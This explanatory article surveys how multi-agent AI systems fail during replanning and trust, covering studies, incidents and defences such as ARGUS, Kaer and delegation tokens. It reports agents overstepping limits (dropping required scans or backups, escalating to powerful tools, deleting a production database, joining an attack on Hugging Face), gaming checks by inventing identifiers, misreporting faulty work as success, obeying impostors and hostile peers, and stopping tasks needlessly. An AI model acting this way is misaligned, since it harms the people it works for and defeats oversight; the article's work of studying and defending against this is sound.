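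The second enactor then cleaned up old plans and deleted the one that the slow enactor had just applied, which removed every network address from the DynamoDB entry. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand. Each enactor had followed its procedure, and the redundancy that AWS had added for safety made the collision possible. In an agent system, too, giving each plan a version number helps only if the agent checks the number and acts in a single operation that no other agent can interrupt.

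Engineers restored the DNS entry by 2:25 a.m. on 20 October, but that didn't end the outage. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, uses a management system that keeps a "lease" on each physical server. The system needs DynamoDB to renew the leases, and many had expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew them all. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout queued another attempt, so the system made no progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

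Engineers had no established recovery procedure for this situation. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues, and the system had re-established all its leases by 5:28 a.m. The original fault had ended three hours earlier, and since then the recovery work itself had kept the system from recovering.

Another backlog delayed the network settings for the machines that customers started next, and AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic, began health checks on those machines before the settings were in place. The checks alternated between failing and passing, so the automation kept taking working capacity out of service and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m., engineers switched off the automatic removal, a safeguard they had to disable to complete the recovery, and the connection errors stopped. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., once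 EC2 had recovered.

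## Does a revised plan keep the safety conditions of the original?

The AWS engineers deliberately switched off a safeguard and turned it back on when they had finished, but an agent that replans can drop one without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the payroll company asks an agent to upload a pay report to an outside auditor. Company rules require a scan for personal data first, but the scanning service is down.

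The agent could run a different scanner and then upload the report, or upload it straight away. Both finish the task and give the auditor the same file, but only the first follows the rule.

Neither recovery runs the original scanner, so counting skipped steps doesn't distinguish them. Attaching the safety condition to an effect works better, for example by requiring that no report leave the company without a clean scan of its current contents. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, call such conditions obligations. A new plan can change any step, provided that every obligation still holds when the effect occurs. Repeating the old steps doesn't guarantee this. If an agent has to copy a file before editing it, a plan that edits first and then copies has the same two steps and still produces a backup file, but the original contents are lost.

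### How often the condition disappears

Ma and colleagues gave seven models twelve kinds of task, each with its own protection: a backup before a file edit, a scan and an authorisation before an upload, or an access check before a database query. They ran 756 trials in three equal groups and judged each trial by what happened to the files and databases rather than by the agent's report.

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Protection lost for any reason | Protection lost after a fault |
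|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| The protective service failed | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

The first row is surprising because agents went without the protection in a third of the runs in which nothing had broken. In the last row, the fault caused 41 runs to lose protection, and about 82 others lost it for other reasons, nearly the same number as in the first row. The gap between 9 and 41 exists partly because agents in the two fault groups didn't run into faults equally often.

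The models failed in different ways. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it usually had none. It worked unprotected from the start in 25 of its 36 runs with a failing protective service. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its runs. Most of the seven models are small or date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

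Of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, 39 still completed the task. An ordinary success rate doesn't show this loss because it compares the final state with the expected one, and the auditor has the report with or without the protection. In a later experiment by the same group, DeepSeek V4-Pro completed all 36 tasks while the protective service was failing, but kept the protection intact in only 19. It would score 100% on a benchmark that checked only completion, but 53% if the benchmark also required protection.

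Clearer error messages didn't stop agents from dropping the protection. In a follow-up with four models, Ma and colleagues varied whether the service reported a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown status, and agents dropped the protection in 30% to 34% of runs with each message. In 68 runs, the agent received cryptographically verified evidence that the protection was missing and went ahead anyway. The executors in the study of blockers did much the same when they knew an approval was missing.

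### Reaching for a stronger tool

An agent can also switch to a tool with wider access rights after another tool fails. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, built 544 scenarios in which an agent has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, some of which bypass validation or approval. Any of the six can do the job, but the ordinary ones return a temporary error at first. Six of eleven models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, but the number rose as it tried more ordinary tools: 5 times before any tool had failed, 13 times after trying one ordinary tool, and 35 times after trying two.

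Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. After such training, one small Qwen model became much less likely to carry out harmful tasks, but its rate of unnecessary escalation rose from 50% to 61%. This makes sense because uploading a pay report is a legitimate request, so the model has no reason to refuse it.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios with and without the errors. Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 6% to 8% of scenarios when everything worked. With errors, they turned to one prematurely in 57% and 63% of scenarios. Labelling each tool with its access level reduced premature escalation, but on several models it mostly delayed escalation until each ordinary tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool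 that was sufficient worked better than labels alone. On the largest Qwen model, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 19% to 51%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It rarely escalated, but it completed only 20% of the tasks under the standard instructions. A second call to any ordinary tool would have worked.

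In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database while improvising a fix for a credentials problem. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes the case, relying on the founder's account. The agent was working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, when it hit the problem. It tried to fix this itself with an access token that was meant for a limited purpose but carried broad rights. A single call deleted the database and the backups stored with it. According to the founder, the agent's written safety rules did not stop the call. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, puts the outage at 30 hours.

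### Keeping the conditions outside the plan

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, keeps the obligations in a contract on the host system, where the agent can't edit them. For an action $a$ in state $s$, the contract $P$ gives a set of obligations $O(P,a,s)$. ARGUS compares these with the trusted evidence $E$ and lists the ones still outstanding:

$$U = \{\,o \in O(P,a,s) : E \text{ does not validly establish } o \text{ in state } s\,\}.$$

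The action can proceed only if $U$ is empty. For the pay report, $O$ contains a clean scan and an authorisation to send the file to the auditor. If the agent has the authorisation but the scanner fails, $U$ contains only the scan. The agent doesn't have to ask for authorisation again, and it can get the scan from any scanner that the contract accepts.

In ARGUS, evidence counts only for the resource it describes. A scan result is tied to the file's destination and to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the agent corrects a typo after the scan, the digest changes and the file needs a new scan. In a test with payments, raising a fee from 20 to 21 invalidated the earlier approval, even though 21 was within the permitted limit.

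An agent can also submit a whole recovery plan for a trial run. ARGUS works through the plan step by step on copies of the files and rejects it if any step would break an obligation. This catches, for example, a plan that edits a file before backing it up. A plan that passes receives a single-use identifier, which becomes invalid if the files or the contract change before the agent uses it.

ARGUS makes its decisive check immediately before the upload, when it examines the current state regardless of which plan or tool the agent uses. One version also checks whether anyone has withdrawn the authority in the meantime. The slow enactor at AWS had no such last-moment check.

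*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a check before the plan is executed. It writes conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order such as "no upload before a scan", and verifies the plan against them. This can reject a bad plan before it does harm, but checking the plan alone cannot reveal whether someone will edit the report after the scan. CaMeLoT therefore works alongside the run-time controls of an older system, CaMeL.

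Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS in a separate set of 864 runs with four models. In half of them, the first three calls to the protective service failed. There were 97 losses of protection in the 288 runs without enforcement and none in the 576 runs with it. As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, a working gate should allow no losses, so the result mainly confirms that the gate worked on these tasks. The gate wouldn't cover a tool that reaches the outside world without passing through ARGUS, or a contract that states the wrong condition.

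Task completion is less predictable. One version of ARGUS only blocked the action, while the other also told the agent what was missing and how to meet the obligation. With the protective service failing, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks under blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, although the uncertainty interval for this gain reaches zero. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4-Pro completed nearly all its tasks under blocking alone, and Qwen Plus gained little from guidance. The trial runs can't explain much of the improvement, because agents executed only 21 pre-checked plans in the whole experiment.

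Blocking looks much worse in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), where a language model checked each proposed action in simulated airline and retail customer service. The system intervened in up to 94% of conversations, but after an intervention the agents finished at most 21% of tasks, and almost none of the harder retail ones. The checked systems also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes). Both models were small, which probably explains some of this. The checker was also weaker than ARGUS, because after three rejected attempts in one turn the system carried out the last proposal anyway. In many cases that counted as successes, the agent had invented a customer identifier to get past authentication.

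### When the failure report steers the plan

ARGUS limits what a new plan can do, but not which agents can influence it. In a loop like Magentic-One's, a confused agent's report can misdirect the whole team, and a hostile agent can put instructions into its report that the orchestrator then follows.

ControlValve, an earlier defence, works out from the task which agents may act in which order and what kinds of instruction each may receive. It then rejects anything outside those limits. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kaer* that this approach fails when a job needs an agent or a step that nobody foresaw. Allowing for every possibility in advance makes the limits too loose to be useful, and rewriting them in response to agents' messages lets a hostile agent control them.

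Mallick and colleagues' proposed system, Kaer, lets the plan change but restricts what a failing agent can say about it. If the legal database refuses the researcher's login, for example, Kaer handles the failure in four steps.

1. The researcher picks "endpoint access denied" from a fixed list of failure conditions. It can't add any text of its own for the planner.
2. The planner, a language model, receives this condition with a list of suggested repairs. It also sees the task, the current plan and earlier repairs, but none of the agents' outputs.
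3. The planner builds a repair from seven operations. It can run a subtask again, change its instructions, permissions or agent, add or remove a subtask, or change which earlier outputs a subtask receives. It can't alter completed work.
4. The orchestrator checks the whole revised plan. Each agent may use only capabilities that it offers and that the user has allowed for the task, and its output may go only to agents that its policy permits. Any further capability needs the user's approval.

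A limit on the number of failures prevents endless repairs. The researcher agent can still make false reports, such as a refused login that never happened, but a false report can only trigger a repair that a true one could also have triggered.

Mallick and colleagues built a benchmark, Cintra, to test this. It has 14 tasks with obstacles that appear only during execution, such as a broken document reader or data in an unexpected place. It also has 14 attacker objectives, including leaking files, ending the task early and getting another agent dropped from the plan. In the attack trials, the agent that reads files is hostile. The table shows the share of attacks that failed in 820 trials and the share of tasks completed in 70 trials without an attacker.

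| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks stopped / tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Terra: attacks stopped / tasks completed | DeepSeek V4-Pro: attacks stopped / tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | 35.0% / 91.4% | 47.8% / 78.6% | 50.1% / 84.3% |
| ControlValve | 69.8% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 34.3% | 78.7% / 54.3% |
| Kaer | 92.3% / 64.3% | 88.0% / 65.7% | 79.9% / 41.4% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 75.7% / 74.3% | 76.3% / 60.0% | 72.3% / 51.4% |

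On the two GPT models, Kaer stops more attacks and completes more tasks than ControlValve. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, it stops about one percentage point more of the attacks but completes 13 points fewer of the tasks. Magentic-One, which has no defence against these attacks, completes the most tasks on all three models. It reads everything the agents write, which helps it work around obstacles but also exposes it to hostile instructions.

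The two versions of Kaer differ only in their failure reports, so the last row isolates the effect of the fixed vocabulary. With free-text reports, about three times as many attacks got through on GPT-5.6 Sol and twice as many on Terra.

Most of the attacks that still worked against Kaer did not rely on replanning. The hostile agent reported success and put its instructions into its output, which the orchestrator passed on to the next agent as ordinary material. In other cases, it did no work and reported that it had finished.

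### What these protections cost

A fixed vocabulary leaves out details that honest agents need to pass on. If the researcher learns that the current overtime rule is in an archive that only another agent can open, it can report "information not found" but can't name the archive. On both GPT models, Kaer solved the same eight of Cintra's 14 tasks and rarely completed the other six, most of which depended on such details. Adding free text raised completion by 10 points on Sol and DeepSeek V4-Pro but lowered it by about 6 on Terra, so it is uncertain how much the fixed vocabulary reduces completion. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an audit of tool servers that points to a similar limit. Typed fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a repair.

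More categories would help somewhat, but each one gives a hostile agent another way to influence the plan. Mallick and colleagues describe an attacker that knows the suggested repairs and chooses its failure reports to get extra inputs. They argue that the policies and the repair limit would contain such an attacker, but they didn't test this.

Both methods also need someone to write the conditions in advance. ARGUS can't enforce a scan that isn't in the contract, and Kaer's policies cover capabilities and the flow of outputs, not the order of effects in general. If the scanner failed in Kaer, the planner could remove the scan and keep the upload, and the revised plan might pass every check. The company could prevent some of this with a policy that lets the report reach the uploading agent only through the scanning agent, but it would have to write that policy before the scanner failed. CaMeLoT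 uses a language model to extract conditions from written rules, which saves work but could mistranslate them.

A protected plan can produce a wrong answer even with the right conditions. ARGUS can establish that a scanner passed this version of the report, but not that the scanner caught everything. Basic Kaer accepts any output that an agent reports as a success. Agents running on DeepSeek V4-Pro often reported faulty work as a success, and Kaer didn't replan because no subtask was marked as failed.

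Mallick and colleagues therefore tried a version in which a language model compares each output with the instructions. If the output doesn't meet them, the model can only assign one of the existing failure conditions, so hostile text still doesn't reach the planner. When the attacker always reported success, this version stopped 96.8% of attacks on both GPT models, up from about 87%. Without an attacker, DeepSeek V4-Pro completed 38 of 70 tasks, up from 29.

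The check is good at catching missing or incomplete work. It has much less basis for flagging the researcher's figure of 40 hours, because that figure does answer the orchestrator's question. The checking model receives the task, the instructions and the agents' outputs, but not the law, and in these tests it was the same model as the planner.

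## Why do agents accept what other agents tell them?

The coder in the payroll system used the researcher's figure of 40 hours because it arrived as part of the job. The coder did not check who had written the message, whether the writer had the authority to set the specification, or whether the figure was right. Acting on another agent's message without such checks is called implicit trust.

### Four things to trust in one message

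Suppose the coder receives this message: "Researcher here. Overtime starts after 40 hours. Please put the new function into the live payroll software tonight." If the coder acts on it without checking, it relies on four things, any one of which can fail while the other three hold.

| What the coder relies on | How it could fail by itself | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender: the researcher wrote the message | Another agent wrote it under the researcher's name | A login or a digital signature |
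| Authority: the researcher may give this instruction | Only the payroll manager can approve changes to the live software | A record of who may approve what |
| Truth: the content is correct | The researcher is usually right, but this time its source is out of date | The current law |
| Competence: the researcher is good at this kind of task | The figure is right by luck, because the researcher can't tell old law from new | A record of its past answers |

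Truth is easy to confuse with competence, which is how often an agent's messages of a given kind are right. A competent agent can still send a false message, either by mistake or deliberately. If the researcher gets 95% of legal thresholds right, the coder should expect one in twenty to be wrong, and proof that the researcher sent the message doesn't change that. Competence is also specific to a task, so a researcher that searches well may still be bad at calculating back pay.

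### Why language models blur them

Most software keeps instructions and data separate by design. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages and messages from other agents as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this is a learned tendency that can fail. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, conclude that a model can't reliably authenticate an instruction, and that better engineering alone won't fix this.

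One paper calls instructions and data "fundamentally indistinguishable" to a model, which seems too strong. In its own tests, one agent rejected more than 14 variations of a message with fake administrator tags. A model can often recognize an instruction that looks out of place, but it has nothing to check a plausible one against.

An agent can also receive another agent's messages in the same form as its user's. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models talk to each other and delivered each model's messages to the other as "user" messages. Developers train models to help the user, so this format gives a peer some of the user's standing without the peer having to claim it.

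That training also has a broader effect. Shapira and colleagues found that agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or forcefully. The agents had designated owners, but they listed files, transferred data and handed over emails for people who had no authority over them, as long as the request didn't look harmful.

An agent that is wrong about who sent a message can then get the other questions wrong too. One researcher changed their display name to impersonate the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash noticed because the account's ID number hadn't changed. But when the same person opened a new private channel under the owner's name, Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and let the impostor reassign administrative access. In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner told Ash about an invented emergency, including false accusations against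 a named person. Ash treated the supposed owner's authority to give orders as a reason to believe the story, and emailed the accusations to its whole contact list.

The same confusion may explain why the false claim in the tests by Xie and colleagues spread much better when it was worded as company policy or an urgent security fix than as an ordinary message. The new wording made the claim look more authoritative but added no evidence that it was true.

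### When another agent makes the request

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tested whether 18 models would run malicious software on request (*The Dark Side of LLMs*, July 2025). Seventeen did so when a user asked directly, and 15 did so when the request was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved. All 18 did so when another agent passed on the request. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply weaker safety rules to them.

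A model counted as vulnerable if it complied even once in up to 18 attempts, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that every model always complied. The comparison between channels also rests on few models, since the peer succeeded with one more model than the user and three more than the document.

There is also a simpler explanation than a special trust in other AIs. The developers of the test had given the receiving agent one job, which was to carry out whatever the calling agent asked. The request also reached it without the manipulative wording that might have alerted a model in the other two channels. In a follow-up with three of the models, the agents had a more limited tool. The request then still worked when it came from a user or a document, but failed when it came from a peer. (With a different limited tool, the peer succeeded again.)

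Buyl and colleagues found some evidence that models don't trust other AIs just because they are AIs. Telling a model only that it was talking to another AI didn't increase its trust. Its trust increased only when it learned of a particular relationship, such as a long collaboration. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, and none of the tests involved a harmful request. Still, both studies fit the idea that agents defer to a *role*. If so, the developer who writes "carry out the instructions you receive" creates much of the vulnerability.

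The evidence on newer models comes from tests with other designs. In the experiments by Mallick and colleagues, the hostile agent still succeeded against Magentic-One in half to two-thirds of trials. The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 refused some improper requests and obeyed others. So the problem did not end with the models of 2025, but these tests differ too much from the earlier one to show whether it has become smaller.

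### Turning trust up

In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether trust makes agents easier to misuse, and by how much. They used 1,488 conversations between two agents, where one holds sensitive information and the other needs help with a task. In a typical case, a project manager agent asks what its team costs. The total answers the question, so names and individual salaries should stay private.

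The trust parameter, $\tau$, describes the keeper's attitude to the agent that asks, and Xu and colleagues set it to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They expected the keeper to give only the total at 0.1, to add averages by job title at 0.5, and to hand over individual records at 0.9. Their main measure is the overexposure rate. For the set $G$ of conversations in one scenario at one trust level, it is

$$\mathrm{OER} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\ell\in G}\mathbf{1}\bigl(O_\ell \setminus A \neq \varnothing\bigr),$$

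where $O_\ell$ is what the keeper finally disclosed in conversation $\ell$ and $A$ is the minimum the task required. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the keeper disclosed anything beyond $A$ and 0 otherwise, so the rate is the share of conversations with an unnecessary disclosure. The table gives averages over 19 scenarios in one agent framework, AgentScope.

| Model | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.9$ |
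|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Part of this rise in exposure is built into the experiment, because raising $\tau$ also loosened the keeper's refusal rules and made its answers more detailed. The differences between models are more informative, since all four received the same settings. Llama-3-8B was as careful as GPT at low trust but by far the least careful at high trust.

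The framework mattered about as much as the trust setting. With DeepSeek at the lowest trust level, the rate was 12% in AgentScope but 38% in AutoGen. That 26-point gap is as large as the average effect of raising trust from 0.1 to 0.9 across the three frameworks tested. A developer who limits trust could therefore lose the benefit through their choice of framework, even though that choice seems unrelated to trust.

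Friendly requests were riskier than hostile ones, probably because an obvious attack is easier to recognise. The overexposure rate was 41% for emergencies and requests outside the normal task, and 20% for impersonation attempts.

The "paradox" is that trust also helps, since Xu and colleagues report that task success rose with it. This half of the finding is much weaker. The success figures they quote for Llama-3-8B (0.05, 0.22 and 0.71) are identical to its overexposure rates, and the chart they cite plots overexposure. In some scenarios, success and exposure may even be the same event. For example, when one agent asks for an access code to repair a submarine module, the agent holding the code completes the task by revealing the secret.

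### Stated trust and actual behaviour

Buyl and colleagues tested whether a developer can find out how much one agent trusts another by asking it. They tried to build trust between two copies of the same model through a few rounds of small talk, a prewritten friendly conversation, or instructions that described an existing relationship. They then measured trust by three methods.

- A questionnaire from psychology asked one model how dependable, predictable and worthy of faith the other was.
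- In investment games, the model decided how much of a budget of up to $100,000 to entrust to the other.
- In a persuasion test, the other model argued against the answer the first would normally give, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer.

Every method of building trust made models easier to persuade. The arguments were identical in every condition and the small talk was unrelated to the questions, so the change came from the relationship alone. The effect on how much models invested was less consistent, and DeepSeek invested less after friendly conversation when the stakes were high.

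Buyl and colleagues then compared the three measures across all variants of their trust-building methods. The measures had little correlation, or a strongly negative one. For instance, combining small talk with trusting instructions did the most to make models persuadable and the least to make them invest. An agent's stated trust is therefore a poor guide to whether it will adopt a peer's false claim. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire partly measures flattery.

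These correlations compare methods of building trust, averaged over three models, so they don't show that each model contradicts itself. They also include only a couple of dozen variants. A low correlation might also mean that "trust" isn't one quantity, as the four components would suggest. Entrusting money to someone depends on how you expect them to act, while changing an answer means accepting that a statement is true.

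### When teammates change their minds

An agent can also influence another without asking it for anything. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a 2026 experiment by Check Point, a security vendor that employs Laurmaa and sells monitoring for agents. The agent under test belonged to a finance team and had to finish a report that required a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. The only correct response was to flag the problem and ask for help.

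Ten teammates posted updates on a shared board, which the agent checked before each action. Check Point scripted all the teammates' messages, which let it change one thing at a time and repeat each condition hundreds of times. It also adjusted the scenario so that the agent broke the rule in about half of the runs, though the actual starting rate differed between series.

The agent opened the restricted folder less often when teammates tried to persuade it to. It opened the folder in 33% of runs without persuasion, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction had been lifted, 9% when they argued that a brief look would do less harm than three blocked tickets, and 17% when one teammate asked it to return a favour.

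In the other main condition, teammates first agreed to obey the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to follow them. The agent broke the rule in 44% of runs with no reversals, 74% with four, and 98% with eight.

Hearing about violations can't have been enough, because the teammates who insisted that the restriction was gone also claimed that several of them had already read the file. Laurmaa suggests that an agent takes a teammate's change of mind as a sign of new information but recognises open advocacy as pressure. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

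The reversals also seem to have reinforced each other. In the adoption model, each teammate who has changed sides has a separate chance of converting the agent. The rise from 44% to 74% with four reversals would then imply about 88% with eight, but the actual rate was 98%. This comparison is rough, since it uses only three figures. In a follow-up, messages from agents that had actually broken the rule had as much influence as the scripted ones, so in a live team, each agent that gives in could add to the pressure on those that haven't.

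In more than 400 violations after a reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate. It gave no reason in about 90% of them, and in the rest it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. An investigator who relied on the agent's own account would therefore miss the teammates' influence.

These results come from one model, which Check Point doesn't name, in a scenario designed to leave it undecided. A model more strongly inclined to follow the rule might hardly react to its teammates. Check Point also has a commercial interest in the result, but the comparison with scripted teammates is a sound way to isolate peer influence, and other researchers could easily repeat it.

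### Peers as a reason to continue

Check Point designed the experiment to resemble an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had improvised a message board to communicate with one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

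In one of the messages that OpenAI later published, as quoted by Laurmaa, an agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agent used the other agents' behaviour as a justification, although it had no bearing on whether anyone had authorised the attack.

This evidence suggests influence but does not prove it. Agents that run on similar models and face the same obstacle may arrive at the same bad idea separately, and an agent that mentions its peers may be excusing something it would have done anyway. METR's finding about motive is consistent with this. It thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them, and each could have had that aim without the others. Check Point's experiment avoids the problem because only the number of reversals changed.

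About 500 agents didn't join. The totals don't show whether those agents read the messages and refused or never saw them, which affects any estimate of how persuasive the messages were.

### Two weeks of live agents

*Agents of Chaos* covers a wider range of behaviour than the experiments. Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, persistent memory, and access to a computer and the chat service Discord, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The project was a search for weaknesses, so its cases show what can happen but not how often. People also started most of the agents' actions.

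In the most serious case between agents, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent the researcher didn't own, to help write a "constitution" for the group's Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit it, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. Ash also shared the constitution with a third agent, Jarvis, and explained it, though nobody had told Ash to. Jarvis therefore received an outsider's rules from an agent it knew, but the case doesn't show that Jarvis obeyed them.

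Flux even had trouble telling who had sent a message. In a shared channel, it mistook its own earlier posts for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare the two. Ash identified the mistake but didn't step in. Flux realized its error after about six minutes.

Two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from a researcher posing as their owner, Andy. It claimed that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord account. Both agents judged that the email was probably a trick and refused to cooperate. But they checked this by asking the Discord account whether it was really Andy, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each then took the other's agreement as further support. They were right, but their agreement was not an independent check, because both agents ran on the same model and relied on the same account.

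In another case, a researcher asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira did it. When they later posted summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira, unprompted, that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira accepted this and said it would stop complying with such requests.

### The case for some trust

Mira's change of policy depended on a willingness to believe colleagues, which also causes cascades. An agent that ignored its peers would be safe from their mistakes but would miss their warnings. Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers, and Mira tried each suggestion and reported which ones failed. This was an easy way to check the advice because a failed download is obvious.

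Most checks aren't so cheap. Suppose a job takes one agent $T$ hours, and $n$ agents divide it equally and work at the same time. Checking a piece of work takes a fraction $k$ of the time needed to do it. If every agent checks what all the others did, the job takes

$$\frac{T}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)k\bigr]$$

hours. For a ten-hour job and four agents, the time is 2.5 hours without checks and 4 hours if a check takes a fifth of the original work. If the only way to check a result is to produce it again, then $k=1$ and the job takes the full ten hours, so the team is no faster than a single agent and does four times as much work. More agents don't solve this. As $n$ grows, the time approaches $kT$, which is 2 hours when $k$ is 0.2.

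The team could instead have only one other agent check each piece. With $k=0.2$, the job then takes 3 hours, but the other two agents still have to trust the checker.

Measurements of the overhead that safeguards add are harder to find. Xu and colleagues added a guardian agent that reviewed disclosures before the keeper made them. At high trust, it lowered the overexposure rate from 71% to 36% for Llama-3-8B and from 50% to 40% for DeepSeek. They describe the extra turns and delay as moderate.

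Too much suspicion can also do harm. When the researcher posing as Andy offered other forms of proof, Doug and Mira rejected them all. That was a sensible response to an impostor, but it would have left a real owner who had lost the account with no way to regain control.

Some of the four components are much harder to check than others. Ordinary software can confirm who sent a message and what that sender may request without repeating the sender's work. Confirming that the overtime threshold is right means going back to the law. It can therefore be reasonable for the coder to trust the researcher's figure when a mistake would be easy to fix, but there is much less excuse for letting the coder put code into the live payroll software on the researcher's word.

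## How can trust between agents be made explicit?

Explicit trust is reliance that is recorded, limited in scope, based on stated evidence and open to withdrawal. The coder can check whether the researcher may order a change to the live payroll software only if someone has recorded who may order what. Payments make a clearer example because their limits are numbers. Suppose Ana asks an AI travel agent to book a trip to Lisbon, and the travel agent leaves the payments to a separate payment agent.

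### What a grant contains

A grant is the record of a permission. Ana's grant to the travel agent needs six parts.

| Part | Ana's grant |
|---|---|
| Identity | The travel agent, which holds a secret cryptographic key that no other agent has |
| On whose behalf | Ana |
| Permitted actions | Reserve and pay for travel |
| Resources | Up to €500 in total from Ana's card, for airlines and hotels |
| Duration | Until 18:00 on Friday |
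| Evidence required | For each payment, an offer from the merchant whose dates match Ana's request |

Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes a similar list from Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, which also includes who issued the grant, whether the agent may act alone, and whether it may delegate further. Without permission to delegate, the travel agent couldn't involve a payment agent. In November 2026, Eichholtzer rated existing government infrastructure as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but she rated the ability to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority as "to be built".

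People tend to describe tasks ("book me a sensible trip"), but ordinary code can't tell whether a trip is sensible. It is better at enforcing limits on resources, such as a €500 cap on payments. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends enforcing resource limits and treating the task description as guidance. It proposes having a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then reviews. The paper acknowledges that users may miss mistakes in a long set of rules, and that people who see too many approval requests start to accept them unread. It reports no experiment, so it is unknown how often the translation would be right.

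### From a user to a travel agent to a payment agent

South and colleagues build on two protocols that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to another, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. Their design has three tokens, which are digital records that a recipient can verify:

- an ID token, in which Ana's login provider confirms who she is;
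- an agent-ID token, which identifies the travel agent and can list what it can and can't do;
- a delegation token, which Ana signs, and which links the other two and sets the limits and the expiry time.

With these, a hotel's booking system can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for Ana, and that she has permitted the booking. Listing an agent's limitations can also prevent a bad handoff. In an example from South and colleagues, a medical portal gives a text-only agent a patient's records, which include a video, and the agent produces a diagnosis without using the video. If the limitation had been listed, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

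The travel agent now issues a second grant, and the two form a delegation chain.

| Grant | Amount | Merchant | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to the travel agent | Up to €500 | Any airline or hotel | Friday, 18:00 |
| Travel agent to the payment agent | Up to €200 | Hotel Aurora only | Tonight, 24:00 |

The second grant satisfies the rule of attenuation, under which a grant may narrow authority but never widen it. If $P_1$ is the set of payments that the first grant allows and $P_2$ the set that the second allows, the rule is $P_2\subseteq P_1$. A careful payment service allows only payments in $P_1\cap P_2$, so it doesn't rely on the travel agent to follow the rule. It would accept a payment of €180 to Hotel Aurora tonight but reject one of €180 to an airline. If the travel agent had mistakenly written €700 in the second grant, the limit would still be €500.

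Attenuation doesn't limit total spending, though. The travel agent could issue three grants of €200 for three different hotels. Each is narrower than Ana's grant, but together they allow €600. Timing can also cause overspending. If the agents have already spent €350, two payment agents checking the budget at the same time can each see €150 left and pay €100, bringing the total to €550.

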